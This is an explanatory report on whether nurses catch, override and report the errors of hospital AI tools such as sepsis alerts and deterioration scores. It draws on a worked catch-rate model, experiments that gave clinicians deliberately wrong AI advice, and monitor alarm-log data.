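# Nurses as the Human Check on Hospital AI: Whether They Catch, Override and Report Its Errors

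## What nurses are asked to check, and what counts as catching an error

Clinical AI is software that learns from data to predict, classify, recommend or write text used in patient care. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), to draft notes and to summarise charts. In 2024 about seven in ten US hospitals ran predictive models inside their electronic health records. Generative AI, which writes text, arrived later. In a survey of 2,174 US hospitals covered by Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% already had it in their health records in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

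Hospitals that install AI systems generally say that a person makes the final decision, and on a ward that person is often a nurse. Whether this arrangement protects patients depends on how often nurses notice that the software is wrong, override it and tell someone who can fix it.

### The AI in one shift

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large AI companies, lists the AI tools that nurses encounter. Wells and Park compiled the list from tools that nurses named in focus groups and from industry and news sources, then refined it with feedback from workshops. The report opens with a composite nurse, Susan, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI during her 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The list leaves out older scoring tools such as the Modified Early Warning Score, for which experts set the points in advance.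 A nurse can add up such a score by hand and see which vital sign pushed it over the threshold, which is rarely possible with a model that learned its own weights from thousands of records.

This evidence comes from a small group of nurses. Sixteen registered nurses from six states took part in the focus groups and about 60 in the workshops, all members of one union, National Nurses United, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (2026), in *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”*. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are, and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare replied that the opinions of sixteen union members are not a measure of its software. The inventory is better evidence of which kinds of tool exist than of how many a typical nurse encounters.

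Susan had asked not to work tonight's shift, but she could find nobody with the power to override the scheduling software. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), citing reporting by Wired, says that HCA has put one such tool, Timpani, into roughly 130 of its 190 locations. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions. Scheduling tools give no advice about patients, but they help determine who is on the floor to check everything else. A critical care nurse in Florida told Wired that on recent shifts all four of her colleagues were junior, so she delayed care for the sickest patients while guiding them.

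Nurses on the floor check risk scores from early warning systems, which estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate and alert staff when the score passes a set threshold. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, described their appeal to Hagland (2026) in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. A heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours sets off an alarm only at the last reading. A model can combine the upward trend with a borderline fever, one episode of vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. The tool Goettl described also uses the free text of the nurse's own notes. This improves prediction but makes the score harder to check against the notes, because it is partly based on them.

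Nurses also get alerts from sensors and remote staff. UC Davis Health in California piloted the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. A nurse there said its alerts flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The hospital decided not to adopt it, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, a central monitoring team sends alerts to the ward. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half are false, and hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Susan's alerts come from a "virtual nurse" whose name and location she never learns. The virtual nurse interrupts her in one room to send her to a patient at risk of falling in another.

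Nurses are also asked to check text that AI writes. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* (2025) describes a phone app from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic records, that records the bedside conversation and places details such as pain scores in draft entries, which the nurse reviews and files. In a child's room, Goettl pointed out, the software also has to work out which voice is the patient's and which the family's. UCLA Health is piloting AI summaries with a small group of nurses and is developing tools to predict falls, suicide and workplace violence. Susan spends part of her night looking for mistakes in AI-written summaries and AI-generated orders. Unlike a false alert, which is over once somebody dismisses it, a wrong pain score that a nurse files stays in the chart, where the next shift may rely on it and another model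 may take it as input.

Some software talks to patients. Susan's hospital has an AI discharge nurse on a wall screen that cannot understand an older man's accent. Mount Sinai in New York has an agent named Sofiya that phones patients before a heart-stent procedure. Annapoorna Kini, who directs the hospital's cardiac catheterisation lab, says Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a Mount Sinai nurse with 37 years' experience testified to the City Council that nurses still have to check the agent's work.

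### Why the checking falls to nurses

Nurses are asked to check AI partly because of their position at the bedside. *Courageous leadership*, a 2026 study of when nurses voice concerns, treats their continuous closeness to patients as the reason they are a safeguard against preventable harm. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* notes that they are also the main recipients of device alarms. (An alarm is a signal from a monitoring device, and an alert is a message from record or prediction software.) Nurses also have information that the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse the medical record, which does not show how patients answer questions or how they walk.

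Hospital protocols attach a task to each alert, such as taking vital signs, starting fluids or calling the doctor. The task usually falls to the nurse, who then has the last chance to refuse it. An emergency nurse in Nevada refused when a sepsis flag led to an order for fluids that he thought dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. His hospital's spokesperson called AI a tool that "supports, not supersedes" staff judgment, and Kaiser Permanente likewise says that decisions remain with care teams. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, the American Nurses Association also holds that AI may assist nursing judgment but not replace it, and that nurses remain accountable for the outcome.

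None of this assigns the job of checking to anyone. An assigned checker would have time set aside for the work, training on the particular tool and the power to stop the tool. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, tells hospitals to designate qualified people with the authority and technical means to intervene. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of bedside AI, calls for accountable roles, continuing training, written rules on which recommendations need independent verification, and ways to override and escalate without professional penalty.

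Many nurses seem to have the practical role without those supports. Antonia Villarruel, dean of nursing at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Penn Today's *AI in nursing raises questions about safety, ethics, and human care* that many organisations eager to adopt AI may lack clear standards for validation, monitoring or accountability. Goettl worries about tools that developers build without nurses' involvement and hospitals then give nurses to use. In a nurses' union survey that Advisory Board (2024) covered, 40% of nurses at facilities where software predicts patient outcomes said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. Discontented nurses were probably more likely to answer a union survey on this subject, but even a much smaller share would mean that some hospitals describe nurses as a human check on the software but give them no way to change its scores.

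### The steps of a check

An override is any decision to dismiss, change or act against the software's recommendation, whether or not the software was wrong. A catch is an override, correction or escalation when the software was wrong. The catch rate is the share of the software's errors that a person stops before they affect care.

To catch an error, a nurse first has to notice the software's output, or notice that a warning should have appeared and did not. The nurse then needs information from another source, such as the feel of the patient's skin or a catheter that the alert did not take into account, and has to judge that the software is wrong. That judgment is hard when the reason for using the model is that it picks up trends people miss. Hospital rules, colleagues and the software itself also have to allow a different course of action, and the nurse has to take it before the drug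 is given or the patient goes home. The last step is reporting the error, which does not help this patient and so is not part of the catch rate, but without a report the same error could affect the next patient.

Theory supports treating these as a chain, in which strength in one link cannot make up for the absence of another. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Noticing and knowing fall under epistemic access, while permission and timing fall under causal power. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects to how an employer designs the overseer's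 job.

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study. Each percentage applies only to the errors that remain after the previous step, so the percentages can be multiplied even though the steps influence one another.

| Step | Chance of success | Errors still on course to be caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the output | 90% | 90 |
| Has independent information | 80% | 72 |
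| Judges the software wrong | 75% | 54 |
| Is allowed to act | 80% | 43 |
| Acts in time | 90% | 39 |
| *Reports it afterwards* | *50%* | *19 caught and reported* |

No single step looks alarming, but together they give a catch rate of 39%. If training made the nurse's judgment perfect, the rate would rise only to 52%, because errors would still get through at the other four steps. If short staffing instead took ten percentage points off each of the first five steps, the rate would fall to about 20%, a larger change than the gain from perfect judgment. A hospital could count on nurses to stop nine errors in ten only if each of the five steps succeeded about 98% of the time.

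Even if the figure is low, some of the remaining errors are trivial, and a pharmacist or physician may stop others before they harm anyone. But a low figure does mean that "a nurse reviews it" only describes a procedure and is not an estimate of how well that procedure protects patients.

### Overrides are not catches

Hospital software often logs overrides, so the override rate is easy to calculate, but the table shows why it is a misleading measure of whether the human check works. The numbers are again illustrative, with 900 of 1,000 recommendations being right.

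| | Nurse follows | Nurse overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right (900)** | 430: sound advice used | 470: sound advice set aside |
| **Software wrong (100)** | 70: error goes through | 30: catch |

These nurses override half of the AI's recommendations, so they are not simply deferring to it, but they catch only 30% of its errors. Of their 500 overrides, 6% are catches. This pattern is quite possible in practice. Correct alerts are often about problems the nurse is already treating, which makes them easy to dismiss, while a wrong recommendation can look routine.

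Most of the 470 discarded recommendations might be harmless for that reason. But if one in ten delayed treatment that a patient needed, that would be 47 patients, more than the 30 whom the catches protected. A nurse who overrode every recommendation would catch every error but make the software worthless. So the catch rate means little without the share of correct advice that nurses override, which is 52% here.

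Missed cases complicate the count further because there is no alert to override, so a useful catch rate counts them separately from false alerts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. A model flags 40 of them, along with 95 patients who do not have it. Its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is 40 in 135, or about 30%. If tired staff dismiss 80% of the alerts without looking, they throw out 76 false alerts and 32 true ones. The software made 105 errors (95 false alerts and 10 misses), and 76 of the dismissals count as catches, so the catch rate is 72% even though nobody checked anything. The dismissals did nothing for the 10 missed patients, and 32 patients with sepsis lost their warning.

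### What weakens a check

Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The bias causes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. *Deciding with the machine* gives a ward example of omission, in which a novice nurse delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls this "AI omission trust" and predicts that it grows as people become more confident in a system. The trust is reasonable in the sepsis example, where only 10 of the 865 patients without an alert have the disease, about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all patients. That low rate also makes the ten hard to find.

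Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people respond more slowly or weakly to warnings after many that needed no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications, found no agreed definition, and proposed one based on desensitisation after repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms. When the warnings come from software, the problem is usually called alert fatigue. According to PSNet, the US patient safety agency's website, most alerts deserve to be ignored, but clinicians then ignore the critical ones as well. If a hospital raises its alert threshold to spare its nurses, there are more cases in which they may wrongly trust the absence of an alert.

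An authority gradient is a difference in rank that makes it hard for the junior person to contradict the senior one. Patient safety writers used the term long before hospital AI, and *Low on the Totem Pole* (Wachter, 2005) is a teaching case about it. Software has no rank, but when a charge nurse or physician passes on an alert as an instruction, a nurse who disagrees with the model is also disagreeing with a superior.

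Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can question decisions or admit doubt without being punished. Kingston, Dowell and Mossburg (2022), in *Annual Perspective*, also define it for the individual, as feeling able to be oneself without fear for image, status or career. *Speaking Up and Taking Action* argues that health care needs it more than most fields because professional hierarchy makes speaking up riskier. Nurses may stay silent when they expect blame, pressure from above or a poor response from managers, according to the 2026 study *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*. A nurse who stays silent may not act against software they have judged wrong, or may not report the error afterwards.

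## Experiments that give nurses wrong AI advice

Hospital override logs seldom record whether the software was wrong, so they do not show what share of its errors nurses catch. In experiments, researchers deliberately give wrong advice to nurses or nursing students and count how many follow it.

These experiments mostly test whether participants can tell that the software is wrong, which is one step of the check. Participants see the case, must respond to it, and can disagree with the AI without anyone's permission, so hospital rules, rank and staffing cannot explain a failure.

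### Misleading predictions in intensive care cases

In the largest experiment, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and the American Nurses Foundation funded the work.

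Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. For every case they saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition they saw only this information. In the others they also saw the predicted chance, as a percentage, that the patient would need emergency attention, or annotations marking the data that mattered for the patient's condition, or both. They then rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for the patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

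The three researchers described the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most correct predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

The percentages are relative to how well participants told emergency patients from non-emergency patients without AI, so a fall of more than 100% means they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients. Suppose, for illustration, that unaided participants rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% fall would close it, and the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. After a 120% fall, participants would rate their concern 0.6 points higher for non-emergency patients than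 for emergency patients. The reported range therefore runs from almost no ability to tell the two groups apart to a mild reversal.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants without AI found easy. When participants saw a misleading prediction on one of these cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. This is a problem for hospitals because a human check should be best at stopping errors in cases that nurses find easy on their own.

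The annotations did little to help nurses spot a bad prediction, although designers often hope that showing the evidence will do so. When annotations were shown alone, their effect was similar to that of the predictions but weaker. Adding them to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the predicted outcome. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that any effect of the annotations "was roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator". One likely reason is that nurses still had to interpret several readings in an annotation, whereas a percentage was already an answer to the researchers' question and was easy to copy onto a ten-point scale. This was only one display, and Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) states the general finding more cautiously, reporting that explanations did not consistently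 offset the harm from poor AI performance.

Follow-on analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods think this happened because the AI changed how participants thought about the patient, not because participants were lazy or consciously decided to leave the work to the AI. Concern ratings are only indirect evidence of thinking, so this explanation is less certain than the result. If this explanation is right, telling nurses to be more careful will not help much, because they were already trying. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who score sleep recordings also could not, on average, reliably tell the AI's correct annotations from its incorrect ones, even though they had marked each recording themselves before seeing its suggestions.

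The headline percentages describe the effects of the best and worst predictions, not the effect of an ordinary tool. A rough calculation shows that an average would be misleading too. If every prediction were among the best or the worst, the worst would have to make up between 31% and 41% of cases before average performance fell below the unaided level. A tool that badly misled nurses about one patient in ten would still show an average gain of over 35%. The researchers therefore want hospitals to test people and AI together, on cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly.

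The experiment measured nurses' concern rather than their actions, so it does not show how often they would catch the AI's errors. A nurse whose concern drops from 7 to 4 might still check the patient.

### Wound images with half the advice wrong

Experiments by a group at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences in Germany come closer to measuring a catch rate, because every question had a right answer. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, the swelling and softening of tissue after long contact with fluid. The analysis covered 133 nurses and 77 physicians, nine in ten of whom worked in inpatient care.

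Each participant first judged six images alone, then judged six images that each came with a recommendation from an image-recognition model. Three of the six recommendations were wrong. The researchers told participants about the recommendations but not that some might be incorrect. They left out workload, time pressure and a complicated interface so that any remaining bias would come from the people making the decision.

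Nurses agreed with 39.4% of the wrong recommendations and physicians with 37.5%, if "not sure" answers count as half an agreement. Both professions therefore caught about 60% of the errors at this step.

Some of those who agreed with the AI's wrong advice would have been wrong without it. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), 481 health professionals judged 30 such images without AI and were wrong about a fifth of the time. The comparison is loose because the study used different people and different images, which five wound experts had agreed on unanimously. Still, it suggests that perhaps half of the errors made by agreeing with wrong advice would have happened anyway. The result for the patient is the same, but these errors come from a lack of knowledge about wounds and have little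 to do with AI.

In 2024, the rates at which nurses and physicians agreed with wrong advice differed by only two percentage points. After a regression adjusted for diagnostic skill, wound training, gender, age and how useful participants found the system, physicians agreed with wrong advice nine points less often than nurses, a significant difference. The gap probably widened because the nurses in the sample had advantages, such as more wound training, that had hidden it. Kücking and colleagues suggest that physicians may be more willing to question a recommendation or less prone to doubt themselves.

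The group's next paper, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), however, found that profession had no significant effect on whether the answer was right. It analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses, who again judged images first without AI advice and then with it. The two papers do not flatly contradict each other, because being right is a different outcome from agreeing with wrong advice. Together they give little reason to think that nurses are much easier to mislead than doctors. The designs match and the samples are so close in size that they may overlap, so the papers are closer to one line of evidence than two.

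In the 2026 experiment, the accuracy of the AI's advice mattered most. Clinicians' odds of answering correctly were ten times as high with correct advice as with incorrect advice. A tenfold difference in odds can look smaller when expressed as percentages. For example, if clinicians given incorrect advice answered correctly 60% of the time, their odds would be 1.5 to 1. Ten times those odds is 15 to 1, or about 94%.

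The clinicians' own qualities had smaller effects than the AI's advice. High accuracy before the AI appeared multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.44, longer work experience by 1.89 and a relevant qualification by 1.40. Together, these multiply the odds by about 6.5, still less than the factor of ten for correct advice. On these estimates, a clinician with all three advantages and wrong advice would be less likely to answer correctly than one with none of them and correct advice.

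### Accepting advice they did not trust

Advice from a language model can sound reasonable even when it is wrong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested how 59 registered nurses and nine physicians responded to such advice. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the advice. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. A physician had checked that every case was plausible and that the wrong advice was in fact wrong.

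Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Excluding them would raise the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations to at most 54%.

The participants had better information about the AI than most ward nurses get. After each case they learned whether the AI had been right, and they gained or lost ten points depending on their decision. By the middle of the session they had seen that it was wrong about as often as it was right.

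They also seem to have sensed which advice was bad. Before any feedback, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted the wrong advice half the time. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in bad advice does not mean people will reject it. A nurse who truthfully says in a survey that she distrusts an AI tool may therefore still follow it.

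The participants still did better than the AI, making the right decision in 942 of 1,428 cases (66%) while the AI was right in 48%. Diagnosing patients in primary care is also not most registered nurses' job, and the experiment was not meant to test whether they could. Other weaknesses could have skewed the result in either direction. The participants came from a paid online panel, the researchers did not check anyone's licence, and in one of the two series the page advanced automatically after 45 seconds. The 50% is a first estimate from a pilot study.

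### Which kind of experience helps

The experiments partly support the common assumption in hospitals that a senior nurse will catch what a junior one misses. The evidence is stronger for specific training in the task than for years on the job.

In the 2024 wound experiment, participants with certified wound care training agreed with 29.1% of wrong recommendations, while those without it agreed with 45.8%. Participants who had judged more images correctly on their own also agreed with wrong advice less often. Those who found the system more useful agreed with its errors more often, and age made no difference. All the factors together explained just under a quarter of the variation between participants.

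In the 2025 study without AI, professionals with more than five years' experience were more accurate than those with less (80.4% against 73.1%), but this advantage disappeared once Kücking and colleagues accounted for formal qualifications and diagnostic confidence. Experience did have an effect of its own in the 2026 analysis with AI advice. However, Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes.

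Studies of other clinicians suggest that experience reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

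In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led experts to change a correct judgment. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had felt confident working alone, but more if they felt confident while using it. A nurse's confidence in an AI-assisted decision may therefore be a poor sign that she has checked it.

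The 7% is not directly comparable with the 50% found by Choudhury and colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which the expert was right at first and then changed their mind. Choudhury and colleagues counted everyone who accepted wrong advice, including those who would have made the same mistake alone, and divided by the number of wrong recommendations.

Specialists can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, participants who had the right answer kept it 85.6% of the time when the AI gave wrong advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time. They were mostly ignoring the software, so the first figure alone would make them seem better at checking it than they were.

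The people who could gain the most from AI are often the least able to check it. In the 2025 study, professionals without a wound qualification were right 73.2% of the time, while the image-recognition model was right 90% of the time. Following the model is sensible for them on average, but it also means they follow it when it is wrong. A wound-care certificate helps a nurse judge a wound, but nothing in these results suggests that it would help her judge a sepsis score.

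### How accurate the software would have to be

If nurses catch only some errors, the software has to make fewer of them. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built a simulation to work out how few. Its central formula is

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right and reliance is the probability that the nurse follows one. The formula assumes that nurses follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. The catch rate is then simply one minus reliance.

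Reliance depends on the situation:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

Here A is the AI's accuracy, E is the nurse's experience in decades, and C is the complexity of the task, from 0 for low to 1 for high. For a novice (E = 0) on a complex task (C = 1) with software that is right 80% of the time, the sum is 0.471 + 0.161 + 0.20 + 0.08, or about 0.91, so the novice follows about 91% of all recommendations. Since 20% of all recommendations are wrong, the novice makes an error in about 18% of decisions (0.91 × 0.20).

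The table applies the same coefficients to more accurate software and to a nurse with ten years' experience, again on a complex task.

| AI accuracy | Novice follows | Novice's decisions in error | Ten-year nurse follows | Ten-year nurse's decisions in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 18% | 79% | 16% |
| 90% | 94% | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| 95% | 96% | 5% | 85% | 4% |

More accurate software reduces the errors that reach patients even though nurses check it less. As accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the novice's catch rate falls from 9% to 4%, but the software makes so many fewer errors that the number reaching patients still drops by nearly three quarters. Tajima calculates that the software must be right about 89% of the time to keep a novice's errors on complex tasks below 10%, compared with 81% for a nurse with ten years' experience on simple tasks.

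In the basic formula a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. Tajima therefore added a second version that includes the nurse's own mistakes:

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − the nurse's own accuracy)

If the novice in the first example is right 70% of the time when acting alone, the overrides raise the error rate from 18% to about 21%. Experienced nurses on simple tasks override far more often, and would follow only 57% of the advice even if the software were perfect. If their own judgment is right 80% of the time, they would make errors in 8.6% of decisions with perfect software, all by overriding a correct recommendation.

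That odd result comes from the assumption that nurses override blindly. Real participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues did better, accepting 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. A third version of the simulation accounts for this ability to tell good advice from bad. If nurses follow wrong advice half as often as the basic formula assumes, the accuracy needed to keep a novice's errors on complex tasks below 20% falls from 78% to 52%. This ability, which the Ohio State participants seemed to lack, therefore matters more to the result than anything else about the nurse.

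The exact figures deserve little weight, because none of the data came from nurses. Tajima fitted the first two coefficients to nine data points from three experiments with 3,502 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants used a machine-learning model to help them predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again.

Tajima chose the other four coefficients from theory, and much of the result depends on them. On a task of medium complexity, which is how Tajima classed the speed-dating predictions, the formula predicts that a novice will follow 77% of the advice from software that is right 80% of the time. The increase to 91% on a complex task comes entirely from assumed numbers. The benefit of experience is also assumed, based partly on the 2026 wound study, so the simulation adds no evidence that experience helps. Tajima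 calls the thresholds illustrative and advises readers to trust the ranking of nurses and tasks over the exact values, but the ranking also follows largely from the assumed coefficients. The simulation is more useful for seeing which quantities matter, and a hospital that measured its own nurses' reliance could use those measurements in it.

### Would nurses do better on a real ward?

Students made up 97% of the participants in the Ohio State experiment, which probably made the harm from wrong advice look larger. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, twice the 4.8-point fall across all participants. But qualified nurses and physicians in Germany agreed with nearly four in ten wrong recommendations, and experienced radiologists also did badly. Using students can therefore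 explain part of the size of the Ohio State effect, but not why there was an effect at all. Some wards also rely heavily on new staff, like the Florida unit where one critical care nurse had four junior colleagues.

A more serious objection is that nobody in these experiments could see or touch a patient. Intensive care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* said that they check AI output against the monitor and then reassess the patient before they act. A nurse who could see that a patient was grey and sweating might well trust that over a reassuring score.

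How much this would help is uncertain. The Ohio State participants already had vital signs and laboratory results that could contradict a misleading prediction, and they did not use them well. Contradictory evidence at the bedside can also leave a nurse unsure what to trust. A nursing student in *Understanding undergraduate nursing students’ learning journeys with artificial intelligence* described a patient who looked really unwell but whom the AI had rated as low risk, and said, "I was confused—should I trust the data or my own clinical observation?" The experiment is also close to the real job for some nurses, such as virtual nurses, who watch patients from another building with little more than a screen.

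Screen-based experiments also leave out things that make checking harder. The German participants had no other patients and no interruptions. When Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure, the pathologists did not abandon correct judgments for the AI's wrong ones more often, but the resulting errors were larger and they relied more on its estimates. So leaving out the bedside probably makes nurses look worse than they are and leaving out the workload makes them look better, and these experiments cannot show which effect is larger. A physical simulation would come closer to an answer. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes one, but its participants were 38 intensive care physicians, not nurses.

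The last objection is that the AI was wrong far more often than any tool a hospital would knowingly keep. Half of the recommendations in the 2024 wound experiment were wrong, as were slightly more than half in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. The error rate strongly affects whether AI does more harm than good. In the earlier illustration, clinicians are right 94% of the time with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. If half the advice is wrong, they are right 77% of the time overall, about as often as the professionals who worked without AI in 2025. That fits the finding in the 2026 wound study that adding AI had no clear overall effect. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, the same clinicians are right 91% of the time, and the AI clearly helps.

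The high error rate is a much weaker excuse for participants' failures to catch the wrong recommendations, because frequent errors should, if anything, put people on their guard, particularly when they get feedback after every case. In practice, errors are rarer and feedback is slow or absent. Kücking and colleagues cite research from outside health care in which high reliability and long use of a system led people to trust it more and perform worse. The speed-dating data suggest a weaker effect in the same direction, with reliance rising by about two percentage points for every ten-point increase in accuracy. A ward nurse would meet fewer wrong recommendations than the participants did, but might well catch a smaller share of them. The nurse experiments can't settle this, because none gave a participant more than 21 cases with AI advice, and a nurse may use the same tool for years.

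## Alarm counts, override records and workload

Nurses were checking machines long before hospitals bought clinical AI. Heart monitors, infusion pumps, barcode scanners and drug cabinets all give warnings or block actions, and many log what the nurse did next. Most of this equipment is not AI. A monitor sounds when a heart rate passes a set limit, and a pump compares the programmed dose with limits in the hospital's drug list. But the records cover real patients, full workloads and warnings that continue for years, all of which the experiments left out.

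### Why most warnings are wrong

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how rare the problem is. Suppose that 5 of 100 patients have a condition. A tool has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 85%, so it gives no warning for 85% of those who don't. It flags 4 of the 5 sick patients (5 × 0.80) and about 14 of the 95 others (95 × 0.15 = 14.25). Nurses get about 18 warnings, of which 4 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 22%. In general:

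positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Here the formula gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.1425), or 0.22.

A patient flagged by this tool is more than four times as likely to have the condition as the average patient, but nearly four in five of the warnings nurses answer are wrong. If only 1 patient in 100 had the condition, about 5% of the same tool's warnings would be correct.

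Hospitals can change the workload by moving the tool's threshold. The middle row below shows the tool just described, and the other two show plausible results for a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True warnings | False warnings | Share correct | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60% | 95% | 3 | 4.75 | 39% | 2 |
| Original | 80% | 85% | 4 | 14.25 | 22% | 1 |
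| Lower | 90% | 70% | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14% | 0.5 |

Lowering the threshold finds an extra 0.5 patients per hundred and adds about 14 false warnings, which is 28 or 29 for each extra patient found. That may be worthwhile for a deadly condition, but the added false warnings take up nurses' time.

The problem is harder for bedside monitors because they measure all day. Even a very sick patient is not in crisis most of the time, so the prevalence of crisis at any one reading is far below 5%.

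### What alarm logs show

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for a month in 2013 for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. Monitors at the 77 beds produced 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

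Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. That figure depends heavily on one patient with a weak electrical signal, who accounted for 45% of the alarms. The share of false alarms varied by rhythm, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is lethal within minutes, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

Many causes were mundane, such as toothbrushing, which can shake the electrodes enough to imitate a dangerous rhythm. One patient had a long-standing irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the default limit of 130, and the monitor alarmed 211 times an hour over a six-day stay. Raising the limit to 150 would have prevented many of these alarms, but nobody changed it. Alarms were also sometimes hard to check on the screen, because the monitors recorded seven views of the heart's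 electrical activity but displayed only two. Occasionally the only view free of interference was one that wasn't displayed.

An alarm can also be accurate but need no action. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

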